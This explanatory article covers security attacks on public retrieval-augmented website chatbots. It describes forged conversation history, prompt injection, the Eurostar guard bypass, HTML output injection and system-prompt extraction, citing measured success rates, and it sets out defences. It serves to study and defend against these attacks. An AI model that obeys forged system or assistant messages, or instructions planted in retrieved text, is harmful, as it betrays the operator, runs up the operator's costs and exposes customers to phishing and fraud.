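# Attacks on public retrieval-augmented chatbots: system-prompt extraction, off-topic coercion and the defences against them

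## How a public document-answering chatbot works, and what there is to attack

A retrieval-augmented chatbot answers questions in ordinary language by searching a collection of documents for relevant passages and passing them to a large language model, which writes the reply. Organisations like this technique, called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), because they can keep the answers current by editing their documents, without retraining a model. The organisation usually rents the model from a firm such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google and pays according to how much text it sends to the model and how much the model generates. *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025), a study of chatbot plugins on more than 10,000 websites, found such chatbots at local governments, universities, charities and international airports.

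The *operator* is the organisation that puts the chatbot on its site and is responsible for what it says. A *visitor* is anyone who uses it, honest or hostile. A hostile visitor may try to read the chatbot's hidden instructions, copy its documents, use it for unrelated subjects, make it give harmful or embarrassing replies, or plant text that misleads other people. These attacks mostly exploit ordinary steps in how the software assembles a reply.

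### One question, from the text box to the reply

A visitor to the website of Northbeck, an imaginary camping equipment retailer, types, "Can I return a tent that I have already pitched once?"

Before the visitor arrived, Northbeck's software had collected the returns policy, the delivery terms, the product pages and some manuals. The automated page readers that Kaya and colleagues tested mostly stripped out the layout and kept all the visible text, which on a shop's product page can include customer reviews. The software then cut this material into *chunks*, passages of perhaps a few hundred words, and ran each one through an embedding model. The model turns a text into an embedding, a list of numbers, often a thousand or more. Passages with similar meanings have embeddings that point in similar directions. The chunks and their embeddings form the *index*, which the chatbot searches for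 relevant passages.

When the visitor presses the send button, the browser passes the question to a server, and the software there computes an embedding for it with the same model. It then compares the question's vector **q** with the vector **c** of every chunk (large indexes use a faster approximation). A common measure is cosine similarity:

cos(q, c) = (q · c) / (‖q‖ ‖c‖)

A value near 1 means that the two vectors point in almost the same direction, while texts that have little to do with each other score near 0. Suppose the policy on used goods scores 0.83, a page on tent care 0.71, an angry customer's review about a refused refund 0.69, and the delivery charges 0.42. The software keeps the *top k* chunks, where k is set by the operator or the plugin's maker. If k is 3, it keeps the review along with the two higher-scoring chunks and leaves out the delivery charges.

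Two properties of this step matter for security. Similarity measures how close a passage is to the question in subject, and carries no information about whether the passage is true, who wrote it or who may read it. A plain top-k search also always returns k chunks, so retrieval alone does not keep a chatbot to its subject. If someone asks Northbeck about photosynthesis, the search still returns the three least irrelevant passages about tents and stoves, unless the operator has set a minimum score.

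Next the software assembles the *context*, all the text that the model receives for one reply. Each piece carries a *message role*, a label that tells the model where the piece comes from. For the tent question the context might look like this:

| Position | Message role | Content | Written by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | system | Standing instructions: deal only with Northbeck's products, orders and returns; rely on the supplied passages; keep these instructions private | Northbeck |
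| 2 | assistant and user | The greeting, then any earlier questions and replies in this conversation | Northbeck, the visitor and the model |
| 3 | tool | Three chunks: the policy on used goods, the tent care page, the customer review | Northbeck, and one customer |
| 4 | user | The question about the pitched tent | The visitor |

The text in the first row is the *system prompt*, which visitors do not normally see. Products differ in the order of the rows and in the role the software gives to retrieved text.

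The model now generates the reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes probabilities for the next token from the context and the reply so far. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of token is. Kaya and colleagues report that website plugins typically set it to 0 or 0.2, which keeps replies fairly predictable. The server sends the finished text to the browser, perhaps with links to the pages used. The model retains nothing afterwards unless the operator has added some form of memory. For a follow-up question, the software assembles the whole context again, including the conversation so far.

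### Instructions and data in one stream

Before the model processes the parts of the context shown in the table, the software joins them into one long sequence of tokens, with special markers where each message begins. The customer's review and Northbeck's instructions then go through the same computation. A command in the review has the same form as a command in the system prompt, and whether the model follows it depends on how it was trained to treat text in that position. Ariel Fogel, a researcher at the firm Pillar Security, said at a security conference in 2026 that no reliable mechanism enforces privilege boundaries between the system prompt, the user's query and retrieved content, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe*.

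Kaya and colleagues place the problem in an older family of injection attacks, which arise wherever commands and data share a channel. In SQL injection, an attacker types a fragment of database language into a web form and the database executes it. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the values separately, so that the database never runs a value as a command. Current language models have no separate channel for data.

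Model makers have tried to make up for this in training. Under the *instruction hierarchy*, a model learns to give system messages the most authority, the visitor's messages less, and retrieved text and tool results the least. The ranking matters when instructions conflict. A Northbeck visitor who asks for an answer in Spanish should get one, since nothing in the system prompt forbids it. A visitor who tells the chatbot to forget about tents and write software should get a polite refusal, and a command inside a customer review should have no effect. Commercial models use the idea, but training doesn't guarantee that a model will always follow the ranking. The ranking also depends on how messages are labelled. If the website's software labels a stranger's text as a system message, as several of the plugins in the study did, the model is trained to give that text the most authority.

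### What there is to protect, and from whom

Security engineers describe a system's exposure in a *threat model*, which sets out what is worth protecting (the assets), who might attack it, what they can do, and by which route. Northbeck's assets are listed below.

| Asset | At Northbeck | What an attack could do |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Rules on returns, tone and permitted subjects | Give a rival the wording, or show an attacker which rules to get round |
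| Index | Policies, product pages, manuals, and a supplier's price list that an employee uploaded by mistake | Let a visitor copy the collection, or read the price list |
| Computing budget | The monthly bill from the model's provider | Run up costs on work that has nothing to do with camping |
| The operator's name | Reputation, and responsibility for what the chatbot tells customers | Put an offensive reply or a false promise into circulation under Northbeck's logo |
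| Other visitors | Customers who trust the answers | Send them to a fraudulent phone number or website |

The computing budget is easy to underrate, because one reply costs very little. But the software sends the earlier conversation again at every turn. Let F be the number of tokens that each turn needs in any case (system prompt, chunks, new question) and t the length of one past question with its reply. Over n turns the model reads

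nF + t · n(n − 1)/2

tokens. With F = 2,000 and t = 250, a conversation of 20 turns comes to 87,500 input tokens, about 44 times as many as a single question. Providers' discounts for repeated text soften the effect, as does software that drops old messages. Long replies add to the bill, and so do models that produce a lot of hidden reasoning before they answer.

The people who might attack Northbeck differ mainly in what they want.

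| Attacker | Aim | Asset mainly at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Curious visitor | To find out what instructions the chatbot has | System prompt |
| Prankster | To get a reply worth a screenshot | The operator's name |
| Competitor | To copy the instructions or the document collection | System prompt, index |
| Free user | To get essays, code or translations without paying for a model | Computing budget |
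| Fraudster | To obtain a promise of money, or to misdirect customers | The operator's name, other visitors |
| Researcher | To demonstrate a weakness and report or publish it | Any of them |

Motive also determines how reliable an attack has to be. The usual measure is the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the intended result. A prankster needs only one success, however many attempts fail. A free user wants a method that works nearly every time, since otherwise it is easier to use a general-purpose chatbot elsewhere. A competitor copying the index has to succeed once for every few chunks. An attack success rate of 2% is therefore alarming if the attacker is a prankster, but may be tolerable if the attacker is a free user or a competitor.

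None of these people needs special access. Kaya and colleagues model the attacker as an ordinary user of the site, who can browse it, send requests to the chatbot and, where the site allows it, post comments or reviews. Northbeck does not require an account, so a blocked attacker can often return in a new session. The attacker sees only the replies. The system prompt, the retrieved chunks and their scores stay on the server, unless the chatbot quotes its sources or the software leaks them. However, most of Northbeck's index comes from pages that anyone can read, and Kaya and colleagues also assume that an attacker can identify which plugin a site uses, for example from its network traffic.

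An attacker can also retry. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1%, that is 63% after 100 attempts and 95% after 300. Real attempts are not independent. At temperature 0, the same message tends to produce the same refusal, so repeating it gains little, but an attacker who rewords the request learns something from each refusal. Limits on the number of messages slow attackers down but also turn away some honest customers.

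The worry about retries has a theoretical basis. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) announced a proof by its scientist Apostol Vassilev that no finite set of guardrails is robust against every adversarial prompt. The proof extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI systems. It establishes that a successful prompt exists but, as NIST points out, gives no method for finding it. An operator can still make the search long and laborious, which may well be enough for a camping retailer.

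### Three ways in

An attacker's text can reach Northbeck's model by three routes.

| Way in | What the attacker controls | Whose replies change |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation | Messages typed into the text box | The attacker's own |
| The network request | Everything the browser sends to the server, in some products including the record of the conversation | The attacker's own |
| The indexed content | A review, comment or other text that the software later collects | Those of anyone whose question retrieves that chunk |

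The browser sends what a visitor types to the server in a structured message, which a visitor with modest technical skill can edit before it is sent. If the server accepts the message without checking it, an attacker may be able to change things that can't be changed from the page itself.

The last column of the table separates two kinds of attack. In *direct prompt injection*, a visitor sends text that makes the model depart from the operator's instructions. Each conversation has its own context, so normally only the attacker sees the result, and it harms Northbeck only if it costs money, discloses something or becomes public. In *indirect prompt injection*, the instructions are in content that the chatbot retrieves later, often while serving someone else. A review an attacker posts in March can change the answer a customer gets in June. This is the main way one visitor can harm another,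 and it is possible only where outsiders can get text into the index.

### Prompt injection and jailbreaking

A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a model to break the safety rules of the company that made it. People often use the word for any successful manipulation of a chatbot, regardless of whose rules it breaks. Kaya and colleagues distinguish jailbreaking from prompt injection by the number of parties involved. Jailbreaking involves two, the model's provider and an untrusted user who wants to get past the provider's safeguards. Prompt injection involves a third, the developer of the application, whose instructions the attacker subverts.

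Suppose a visitor persuades Northbeck's chatbot to write a school essay on photosynthesis, although the system prompt restricts it to camping equipment. This is prompt injection but not a jailbreak, because the model's maker has no objection to such essays. Someone who coaxes instructions for a weapon out of a general-purpose chatbot has performed a jailbreak without overriding any operator's instructions. On Northbeck's site, the weapon request would usually break both the maker's rules and Northbeck's.

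Some sources define prompt injection more broadly. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in a risk list from the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project, treats jailbreaking as a form of it. Willison (2024), the software developer who popularised the term prompt injection, called the same classification a mistake when NIST adopted it in a January 2024 report. The broad usage makes some sense because both attacks arrive through the same text box and often use the same tricks. But keeping jailbreaking and prompt injection separate is more useful to an operator, because it shows which attacks the model maker can be expected to help prevent. Model makers train their models to refuse requests for weapon instructions but have no reason to train them to refuse questions about photosynthesis, so a model with an excellent record against jailbreaks may still do the pupil's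 homework at Northbeck's expense.

The definition doesn't depend on intent. OWASP notes that a user can trigger a direct injection by accident, and a Northbeck customer might do so by pasting in a long email full of instructions.

### What "public" changes

Many organisations use the same technology for internal assistants. Employees sign in to use them, so the employer can identify them from the logs, and they could lose their jobs for misuse. The software can check each employee's permissions before it retrieves a document, and can give each a quota. A public site without accounts has no user permissions to check, so everything in Northbeck's index is in effect available to everyone, including the supplier's price list. Each reply also appears under the company's name to anyone who visits the site, and visitors can share screenshots of it.

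An internal assistant, however, usually has far more worth stealing than a public chatbot, and often the power to act on it. Zenity Labs, the research arm of a security company, described an attack on Microsoft's M365 Copilot, an assistant for office work, in which the assistant gave out the wrong bank details while citing a reputable file, so the victim sent money to the attacker. A chatbot that only answers questions about tents cannot do that kind of damage until its operator connects it to payments or customer accounts. A public chatbot tends to face more attackers, but they have less to gain, and an operator who adds order lookups or refunds gives up much of that advantage.

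### The usual catalogues

Security teams mostly take their vocabulary for these threats from two catalogues, both of which have changed since 2025. The OWASP (2026) Top 10 for LLM Applications, which ranks risks, came out in August 2026 and replaced the 2025 list. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the new order, with prompt injection first, sensitive information disclosure second and excessive agency third. Excessive agency means that a system has more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs. Several lower entries closely match Northbeck's assets. Unbounded consumption (sixth) covers the computing budget, hidden context exposure (eighth) covers the system prompt and other text the operator did not mean visitors to see, and vector and embedding weaknesses (ninth) cover the index.

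OWASP based the ranking mainly on a vote among practitioners, which it combined for the first time with a record of real incidents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP's explanation is that teams work hard to prevent injection, so fewer clean exploits reach public databases. That may be right, but the incident count can't confirm it. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) explains that the incidents came from public vulnerability databases, which are unlikely to record a retailer's chatbot writing someone's homework. The order of the list is therefore a weak guide to priorities for a public chatbot with no tools.

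The US non-profit MITRE publishes ATLAS, a catalogue of the steps attackers take, with countermeasures and case studies. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that it has moved to monthly releases and gained more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques in its latest phase of work. The same project built test scenarios for prompt injection against organisations' chatbots. Some ATLAS techniques cover reconnaissance. In "Gather RAG-Indexed Targets", for example, an attacker works out which sources feed an index in order to tamper with them. At Northbeck, they could begin by noticing that the chatbot's answers draw on customer reviews.

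## What the software around the model lets a visitor do

The model retains nothing between replies, so the software around it has to store the conversation. If the only copy is in the visitor's browser, the visitor can rewrite it, and the model then answers from a conversation that never took place.

### Seventeen plugins

Many small organisations install a ready-made plugin instead of writing this software themselves. Kaya and colleagues, who presented their study at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, examined 17 such plugins, seven for the publishing system WordPress and ten that work on any website. They then searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for the plugins' code. It appeared on 10,417 websites in August 2024 and on 17,474 in April 2025. The researchers checked 200 of these sites at random and found that 125 had a chatbot that answered. Some of the others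 had failed because the site's owner had used up the OpenAI quota.

Three of the plugins hold a connection open for the whole conversation, which preserves the record of it. The other 14 send each message as a separate web request, which retains nothing from the previous one. Some of these 14 store the conversation on a server or use a service from the model's provider that does so. Eight of them leave it in the browser, which sends part or all of it back with every new message. None of these eight, which together ran on about 8,000 sites, checked that the returned conversation was genuine.

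### Forging the conversation

Suppose Northbeck uses one of these eight plugins. An attack then goes as follows.

1. The visitor asks an ordinary question about tents. The browser prepares a list of messages for the server, each with a role and a text: the greeting under the assistant role, the question under the user role.
2. The visitor intercepts this request with a free tool that web developers use every day, and edits it before it leaves the computer.
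3. They add a message that Northbeck never wrote. Under the assistant role, it might be a reply in which the chatbot has apparently agreed to write software. Under the system role, it might be a new instruction that adds programming to the chatbot's duties.
4. The server adds the real system prompt and any retrieved chunks, and passes everything to the model.
5. The model generates a reply from a context in which the forged message has the same form as a real one.

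Seven of the eight plugins accepted forged messages under both roles, and the eighth accepted them only under the assistant role. Northbeck would have trouble noticing such an attack, because the plugins' dashboards show the original greeting even if the attacker has replaced it, and they omit system messages. The owner sees an odd answer without the instruction that produced it.

Kaya and colleagues tried the attack on 300 live chatbots, picked at random from the customers of the most widely used plugin. A plain request for the system prompt worked on 1% of them. A forged system message claiming that engineers were debugging the chatbot worked on 56%, and the same message under the assistant role worked on 55%. In all, 219 chatbots (73%) leaked their prompts. These figures imply that roughly 100 of the 219 leaked under only one of the two roles, so an attacker who fails with one has good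 reason to try the other.

The researchers had no copies of the real prompts, so they counted a success when a reply contained at least three sentences that read like instructions to a chatbot, word for word or in paraphrase. A model could make up such text, but wholesale invention is unlikely because 31% of the recovered prompts were exact copies of known templates, mostly from the plugin's own maker, and 76% contained more than four-fifths of a known template. The 1% baseline does exaggerate the attack's advantage, though, because a skilled attacker confined to the text box would do more than simply ask for the prompt.

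Most of the prompts contained little worth stealing. Owners had typically added a name for the chatbot, the firm's address or a preferred tone. About 97% of the prompts told the chatbot to decline questions outside its scope.

### Eleven models, three goals

Kaya and colleagues built their own chatbot, a sales agent for a water bottle maker, to separate the software's effect from the model's. They ran it on five OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini), three from Anthropic (Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4) and three from Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro).

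The attacker had three goals. The first was *system-prompt extraction*, recovering the chatbot's hidden instructions. The second was *task hijacking*, getting the chatbot to do unrelated work, in this case writing a short Python program. The third was *tool hijacking*, getting the chatbot to misuse a tool, which is a function in other software that the model can call. The test chatbot had a tool that posted a notice to a fixed channel in Slack, a workplace messaging service, whenever a visitor mentioned certain topics. The attack succeeded if the chatbot posted the attacker's web link to a channel that the whole organisation reads, which an attacker could use to start a phishing campaign.

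The researchers tested each goal with three system prompts. The weak prompt assigned the role of sales agent but set no strict limits on other work. The hardened prompt forbade tasks unrelated to that role, and the third also explicitly forbade programming. They ran each combination of model, prompt, role and goal ten times. The table gives the average success rates.

| Goal | System prompt | Forged system message (OpenAI's 5 models) | Forged assistant message (all 11) | Ordinary user message (all 11) |
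|---|---|---|---|---|
| System-prompt extraction | Weak | 54% | 41% | 28% |
| | Hardened | 60% | 38% | 0% |
| | Hardened, programming forbidden | 60% | 42% | 1% |
| Task hijacking | Weak | 98% | 59% | 10% |
| | Hardened | 62% | 38% | 0% |
| | Hardened, programming forbidden | 24% | 15% | 0% |
| Tool hijacking | Weak | 30% | 48% | 37% |
| | Hardened | 40% | 67% | 38% |
| | Hardened, programming forbidden | 60% | 71% | 37% |

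The forged system messages were tested only on OpenAI's models because the others accept a single system message and usually return an error if given a second, so the columns are hard to compare. On OpenAI's models alone, task hijacking under the weak prompt succeeded in 98% of runs with a forged system message, 52% with a forged assistant message and none with an ordinary user message. Under the same conditions, tool hijacking succeeded in 30% of runs with a forged system message, 4% with a forged assistant message and 2% with an ordinary user message, although the tool-hijacking rows make the forged system message look less effective.

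If a site checks its incoming requests, an attacker can send only ordinary messages (the last column). In that case, a hardened prompt stopped almost all the extraction and task-hijacking attacks. Even under the weak prompt, only 11 of 110 ordinary messages obtained the Python program, ten from Gemini 2.0 Flash and one from Gemini 2.5 Flash. (The rate is given as about 20% in the study's text, but the average in its table is 10%.) When the attacker forged a system message, the hardened prompt still failed in most runs.

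Tool hijacking did not follow this pattern. Hardening the system prompt had no effect on attacks sent as ordinary user messages, and forged messages succeeded more often with it than without. The 37% average comes almost entirely from Claude 3.5 Haiku and all three Gemini models, which were hijacked in every run. The other seven models almost never were. An operator who connects tools to a chatbot therefore can't rely on a prompt written to keep it on topic to prevent hijacking as well.

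These rates apply to the particular models and wordings tested. For each goal, the researchers wrote five variants of the attack and kept the one that worked best in trials on some of the models. They did not adapt it to each model's refusals, so a persistent attacker might succeed more often. The models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, and newer ones may well resist the same text.

### Why a changed label works

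Model makers teach the instruction hierarchy with examples in which a user message contradicts the system message and the model refuses. Kaya and colleagues point out that forging a message changes as little as one token, the role label, which puts the attack outside the cases that the training covered. Better training of this kind would not help much, because the forged message carries the label that the model learns to trust.

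*Trojan Horse Prompting* (2025) attributes the success of forged assistant messages to uneven safety training, which teaches models to guard against harmful requests from users but does too little to make them check whether their own earlier messages are genuine. The model then continues a conversation in which it appears to have already agreed.

The technique works for jailbreaks too. Russinovich and Salem (2025), in *Jailbreaking is (Mostly) Simpler Than You Think*, forged a reply that offered forbidden information, then added a message in which the user accepted the offer. They tried 11 harmful requests, up to five times each, on models that included GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The attack worked for at least one request on every model except the two Llama 2 models.

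Correct labels do not guarantee protection. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) examined how models internally represent who is speaking, and found that when the label and the style of a text conflict, the style dominates. A message under the user role that is written like a system instruction may therefore acquire some of a system instruction's authority. In the water-bottle experiment, the label made a large difference even though the attack text was much the same under every role. The comparison is not quite clean, since the user version combined in one message what the forged versions spread over two. The two findings are compatible, because correct labels can remove much of the attacker's advantage and still leave some room for imitation.

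### A flaw in the model or in the application

If Northbeck could rent a model that applied the instruction hierarchy perfectly, the model would always refuse a visitor's request for a Python program, however persuasive. It would still write the program for a visitor who forged a system message, because the label would mark the forgery as Northbeck's own instruction.

Northbeck can use this thought experiment to sort its problems. If a perfect model would stop the attack, the weakness is in the model, and changing models, rewording the system prompt or adding filters will reduce the risk but not eliminate it. If the attack would work even on a perfect model, the weakness is in the application, and a programmer can usually remove it. Application weaknesses are also easier to test for, because a missing check fails in the same way every time, whereas a model that has refused a hundred attempts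 may comply with the next.

Tool hijacking involves both kinds of flaw. The model picks the wrong channel, but it can do so only because the software lets it choose the channel. Kaya and colleagues had a language model add rules against misuse to the tool's written instructions, which cut the success of their attacks by 40–75%. The conference's reviewers noted that it was unclear how well such defences would withstand strong adaptive attacks. If Northbeck's notices always go to one channel and concern a few known topics, a programmer can hard-code the channel and the topics so that no wording from a visitor will change them.

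Published faults in this kind of software are mostly conventional. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) analysed 295 security advisories on GitHub, the code-sharing site, for software connected with language models. It found that familiar injection flaws formed the largest group, and it found no weakness specific to language models. However, advisories mainly record faults in code, so they provide little evidence of how easily the models themselves can be manipulated.

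### Repairing the history, and who did

The simplest repair for forged histories is to keep the conversation on the server and accept only the newest message from the browser, always under the user role. Russinovich and Salem caution that storing every user's conversations can be expensive and suggest signatures as a more scalable alternative. The history can then stay in the browser. For message number i of conversation c, with role rᵢ and text mᵢ, the server computes a short code

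sᵢ = MAC(K, c ‖ i ‖ rᵢ ‖ mᵢ)

Here K is a secret key that never leaves the server, and ‖ means concatenation. MAC stands for message authentication code, a function whose output nobody can feasibly produce without the key. The browser returns each message with its code, and the server recomputes every code and rejects the request if any differs.

If the authentication code does not cover a message's role, a visitor can relabel one of their own correctly signed messages as a system message. If it does not cover the conversation, they can move messages between conversations.

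Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and Mukharom (2026) tested similar integrity checks in *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers*. For each model, the checks caught all 126 alterations to the stored history and raised no false alarms. Filters that looked for suspicious wording flagged 35–50% of harmless sessions. A signature only shows that a message is unaltered, so it doesn't protect against a manipulative message that the visitor typed.

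Kaya and colleagues reported the flaw to the makers of all eight plugins in October 2024, and four replied within three days. The maker of the most popular plugin, which accounted for about half of the affected sites, had moved the history to its servers by December and given customers stricter prompts that forbid programming. The maker of the second most popular replied that some customers' workflows depend on being able to modify messages. That plugin now logs a warning when it detects a forged message but still lets the message through. The researchers don't report that any of the other six fixed this flaw. By their counts, the seven unrepaired plugins were on about 3,800 sites in August 2024 and 5,700 in April 2025.

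### Eurostar's chatbot

The train operator Eurostar signed its chatbot's messages, but a visitor could still forge the chat history. Donald (2025) gives a first-hand account in *Eurostar AI vulnerability*, having come across the chatbot while planning a trip. Donald works for the security company Pen Test Partners. The chatbot's refusals were always word-for-word identical, whereas a model's own would vary a little, which suggested a separate guard in front of the model.

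The browser sent the whole conversation with every message. The guard checked the newest message, and the server signed it if it passed. But the server verified the signature on only the newest message, so Donald got past the guard by leaving that message empty and putting the real request in an earlier one. The chatbot then disclosed which model it ran on and, after more prompting, its system prompt.

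Donald found two other faults. The system prompt told the model to format its answers in HTML, and the chat window displayed them without removing dangerous code. Donald could therefore get the chatbot to return code that ran in the browser. The server also accepted invented conversation identifiers, such as "hello". An attacker might be able to combine the two faults by planting code in a conversation that another customer's browser would later load. Donald did not try this, because Eurostar's rules for security researchers did not allow it.

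Eurostar did not answer the first report, sent on 11 June 2025. In July, after moving its reporting scheme to an outside firm, it could find no record of the report. According to City AM's *Eurostar’s new AI chatbot left customers exposed*, the company says the chatbot was never connected to customer accounts. Eurostar has since repaired the flaws, though Donald was not sure the repairs were complete.

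Mldangelo, a developer of the security-testing tool Promptfoo, objected that most of this was not a vulnerability. A vulnerability, mldangelo argued, requires a crossed security boundary and demonstrated harm, and Donald had shown neither. Getting past the guard of a help chatbot without tools only lets a visitor steer the model with different text, and several companies publish their system prompts anyway. The objection is fair with regard to other customers, but it gives too little weight to the operator, who added a guard to keep the chatbot to train travel and pays for whatever gets past it. Mldangelo accepts that the unfiltered HTML is a real bug, though a minor one as long as the program runs only in the attacker's own browser.

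Quarkslab, a security firm, showed how such a bug can reach other people. During an authorised attack on a customer's live system, its testers got the chatbot to return a program that read the login cookie, the small file that keeps a user signed in. The system had stored the cookie without the setting that hides it from such programs. Each conversation also had a predictable web address, and the server didn't check who requested it. The testers could therefore have sent an administrator a link to their own conversation and taken control of the platform once the administrator opened it. They started from a user account with few privileges. An anonymous chatbot like Northbeck's gives an attacker less to steal, unless employees read its conversations in a tool that displays HTML.

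A similar combination affected Lena, Lenovo's customer service chatbot. OECD's *Lenovo AI Chatbot Vulnerability Exposes Users to Cyberattacks* (2025) reports that attackers could have used it to steal session cookies before Lenovo fixed it. The long-standing remedy in all these cases is to display the model's output as plain text or pass it through a filter that allows only a short list of harmless formatting.

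### Secrets sent to the browser

An attacker does not always need to manipulate the chatbot. Four of the 17 plugins in Kaya and colleagues' survey exposed the system prompt in plain text, and one of the four makers promptly fixed this. Another plugin, used on more than 130 sites, connected to OpenAI directly from the visitor's browser, which gave every visitor the operator's API key. This key works like a password to a paid account. Anyone who copies it can use OpenAI's models from their own computer, without the chatbot's system prompt or message limits, until the operator's credit runs out. The plugin's maker had only partly fixed the fault when the study appeared.

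The most popular plugin revealed which tools each chatbot had and the raw data that passed between the tools and the model. Kaya and colleagues used this to count 144 chatbots with active tools in April 2025, two months after the plugin introduced tools. Forty-two had tools that the sites had built, apparently for jobs such as looking up orders or recovering passwords. *Wild Chatbots*, an earlier poster from the same project by Landerer, Martinez and colleagues, reports that three plugins on more than 250 university websites exposed administrators' uploaded documents word for word.

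An attacker can combine small disclosures of this sort. *From Recon to Full System Prompt Exfiltration*, Akdag's poster at the 2026 hacker conference DEF CON 34, describes a five-stage attack on a support chatbot in live use at an unnamed company, carried out under a bug bounty programme (a scheme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws). Using only a browser and no account, Akdag obtained the complete system prompt, the internal tool definitions and detailed information about the infrastructure. Each stage exploited a different design fault.

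### Chatbots that use email

Many support chatbots offer to email a transcript of the conversation. *Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026), a write-up of another DEF CON 34 talk, shows how a visitor can use this feature for phishing. The visitor steers the conversation so that the transcript contains a fraudulent message, then has it sent to a victim from the company's real support address. De Ceukelaire, a founding member of the bug bounty company Intigriti, earned more than $50,000 in a few weekends from these and related flaws.

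Some chatbots also continue the conversation by email, which allows more serious attacks. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire found chatbots that accepted the visible sender address as proof of identity, although anyone can forge one. An attacker could write to the chatbot in a customer's name, ask for account details and have the reply copied to themselves. Checking the sender did not always prevent this. An email can carry more than one sender address, and in one attack the mail system verified the attacker's address while the chatbot looked up the victim's account. In another, the attacker used an email address with extra text inside it, which the mail system ignored but the customer database read as a request for someone else's record.

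These are faults in the application by the test above, because even a perfect model would answer a customer whose identity the software appeared to have confirmed. The fix is to look up accounts only by an identity the software has verified, never by an address taken from the message.

History forging can also be done by email. Replies usually quote earlier messages, and some support systems turn the quoted lines back into separate turns of the conversation. In one of the write-up's examples, an attacker types a fake quotation in which the support team has already approved a refund of $4,200. The system displays it as a message from the company's own staff, and the agent pays.

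## What counts as extracting a system prompt, and how it is done

On a website that keeps its own record of each conversation, a visitor can't forge messages and has to extract the system prompt by typing. Several research groups have measured how often this works, but they define success differently, so a success rate means little without its definition. Kaya and colleagues looked for three sentences that read like instructions. Others required nearly every word of the prompt, and some accepted a general description.

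### Wording, meaning and working substitute

*System-prompt extraction* means recovering the wording, meaning or working effect of a system prompt through the chatbot. Suppose Northbeck's prompt tells the chatbot to offer store credit before mentioning a refund.

| Grade | What the attacker ends up with | How to check it | At Northbeck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | The text, or nearly all of it | Compare it with the original word by word | A copy of the sentence about store credit |
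| Meaning | The rules, in other words | Check that each rule is present and none is reversed | A note that the chatbot offers credit first |
| Working substitute | A prompt that makes another model behave alike | Put the same questions to both chatbots and compare the answers | A rival's chatbot that handles returns in the same way |

In *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) call two prompts functionally equivalent if they elicit comparable behaviour on the task. A substitute prompt can therefore be equivalent to the original without sharing a sentence with it.

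The words "through the chatbot" exclude prompts written independently. A competitor could write a prompt for a camping shop without ever visiting Northbeck's site, and it might work much like Northbeck's. That isn't extraction, because the competitor would have written the same text whatever Northbeck's prompt contained. A useful test is whether the attacker would have ended up with something different if Northbeck had written a different prompt.

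A correct paraphrase passes this test at the grade of meaning, but instructions the model has invented fail it, however fluent they are. Models can easily write plausible instructions for a shop's chatbot (be friendly, keep to the subject, protect customers' data), and some will match the real prompt simply because most such prompts contain them.

Rules inferred from refusals are harder to classify. A visitor who describes twenty different returns and notes how the chatbot handles each may work out the store credit rule, although the chatbot never mentions its instructions. This counts as extracting part of the prompt's meaning, since a different rule would have produced different answers. But a refusal can also come from the model's training or from a separate guard like Eurostar's. The visitor learns how the whole chatbot behaves and can only guess which part is responsible, though that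 may not matter to a rival who wants a substitute.

### Measuring how close a copy is

For wording, Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023), in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, used two measures. An exact match requires every sentence of the prompt to appear in the attacker's guess. An approximate match allows small differences. For a prompt p and a guess g, it requires

|LCS(p, g)| / |p| ≥ 0.9

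where LCS is the longest common subsequence, the longest series of tokens that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed.

Many later studies report BLEU, a score from machine-translation research that counts the short runs of words two texts share. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how badly it can mislead. The original instruction tells an agent to open the user's calendar, identify upcoming meetings and summarise the scheduled events. One supposed extraction repeats this almost word for word, but orders the agent to refuse each step. The overlap, counting punctuation marks as words, is as follows.

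| Length of run | Runs in the false extraction | Also in the original | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 31 | 24 | 77% |
| 2 words | 30 | 20 | 67% |
| 3 words | 29 | 16 | 55% |
| 4 words | 28 | 12 | 43% |

BLEU is the geometric mean of these shares, with a deduction for texts shorter than the original, which does not apply here:

BLEU = 100 × (24/31 × 20/30 × 16/29 × 12/28)^(1/4) = 59.11

A second extraction preserves the meaning of the original instruction, but formats it with tags and refers to future appointments and a short overview. It scores 2.54 because it shares hardly any word sequences with the original. The first extraction scores far higher, yet an attacker who relied on it would believe that the agent must not access the calendar.

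Cosine similarity between embeddings is less affected by rewording, so researchers often use it to compare meaning. But it mostly reflects whether two texts share a subject, a weakness that also matters in retrieval. In another of Li and colleagues' examples, an attack on a warehouse stock-control bot only got it to return its usual report form, with most of the fields marked as not available. This output scored 82.91 out of 100 for similarity to the bot's prompt. A reconstruction that contained the bot's functions and decision rules scored only slightly higher, at 85.24.

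The researchers therefore added a measure called structural keyword matching. A language model lists the names, technical terms and rules in the original, and the score is the percentage of them that the extracted text contains. On this measure the empty form scored 43 and the reconstruction 100. However, additions do not lower the score. The reconstruction also lists duties, such as regulatory compliance and supplier reliability, that the original never mentions.

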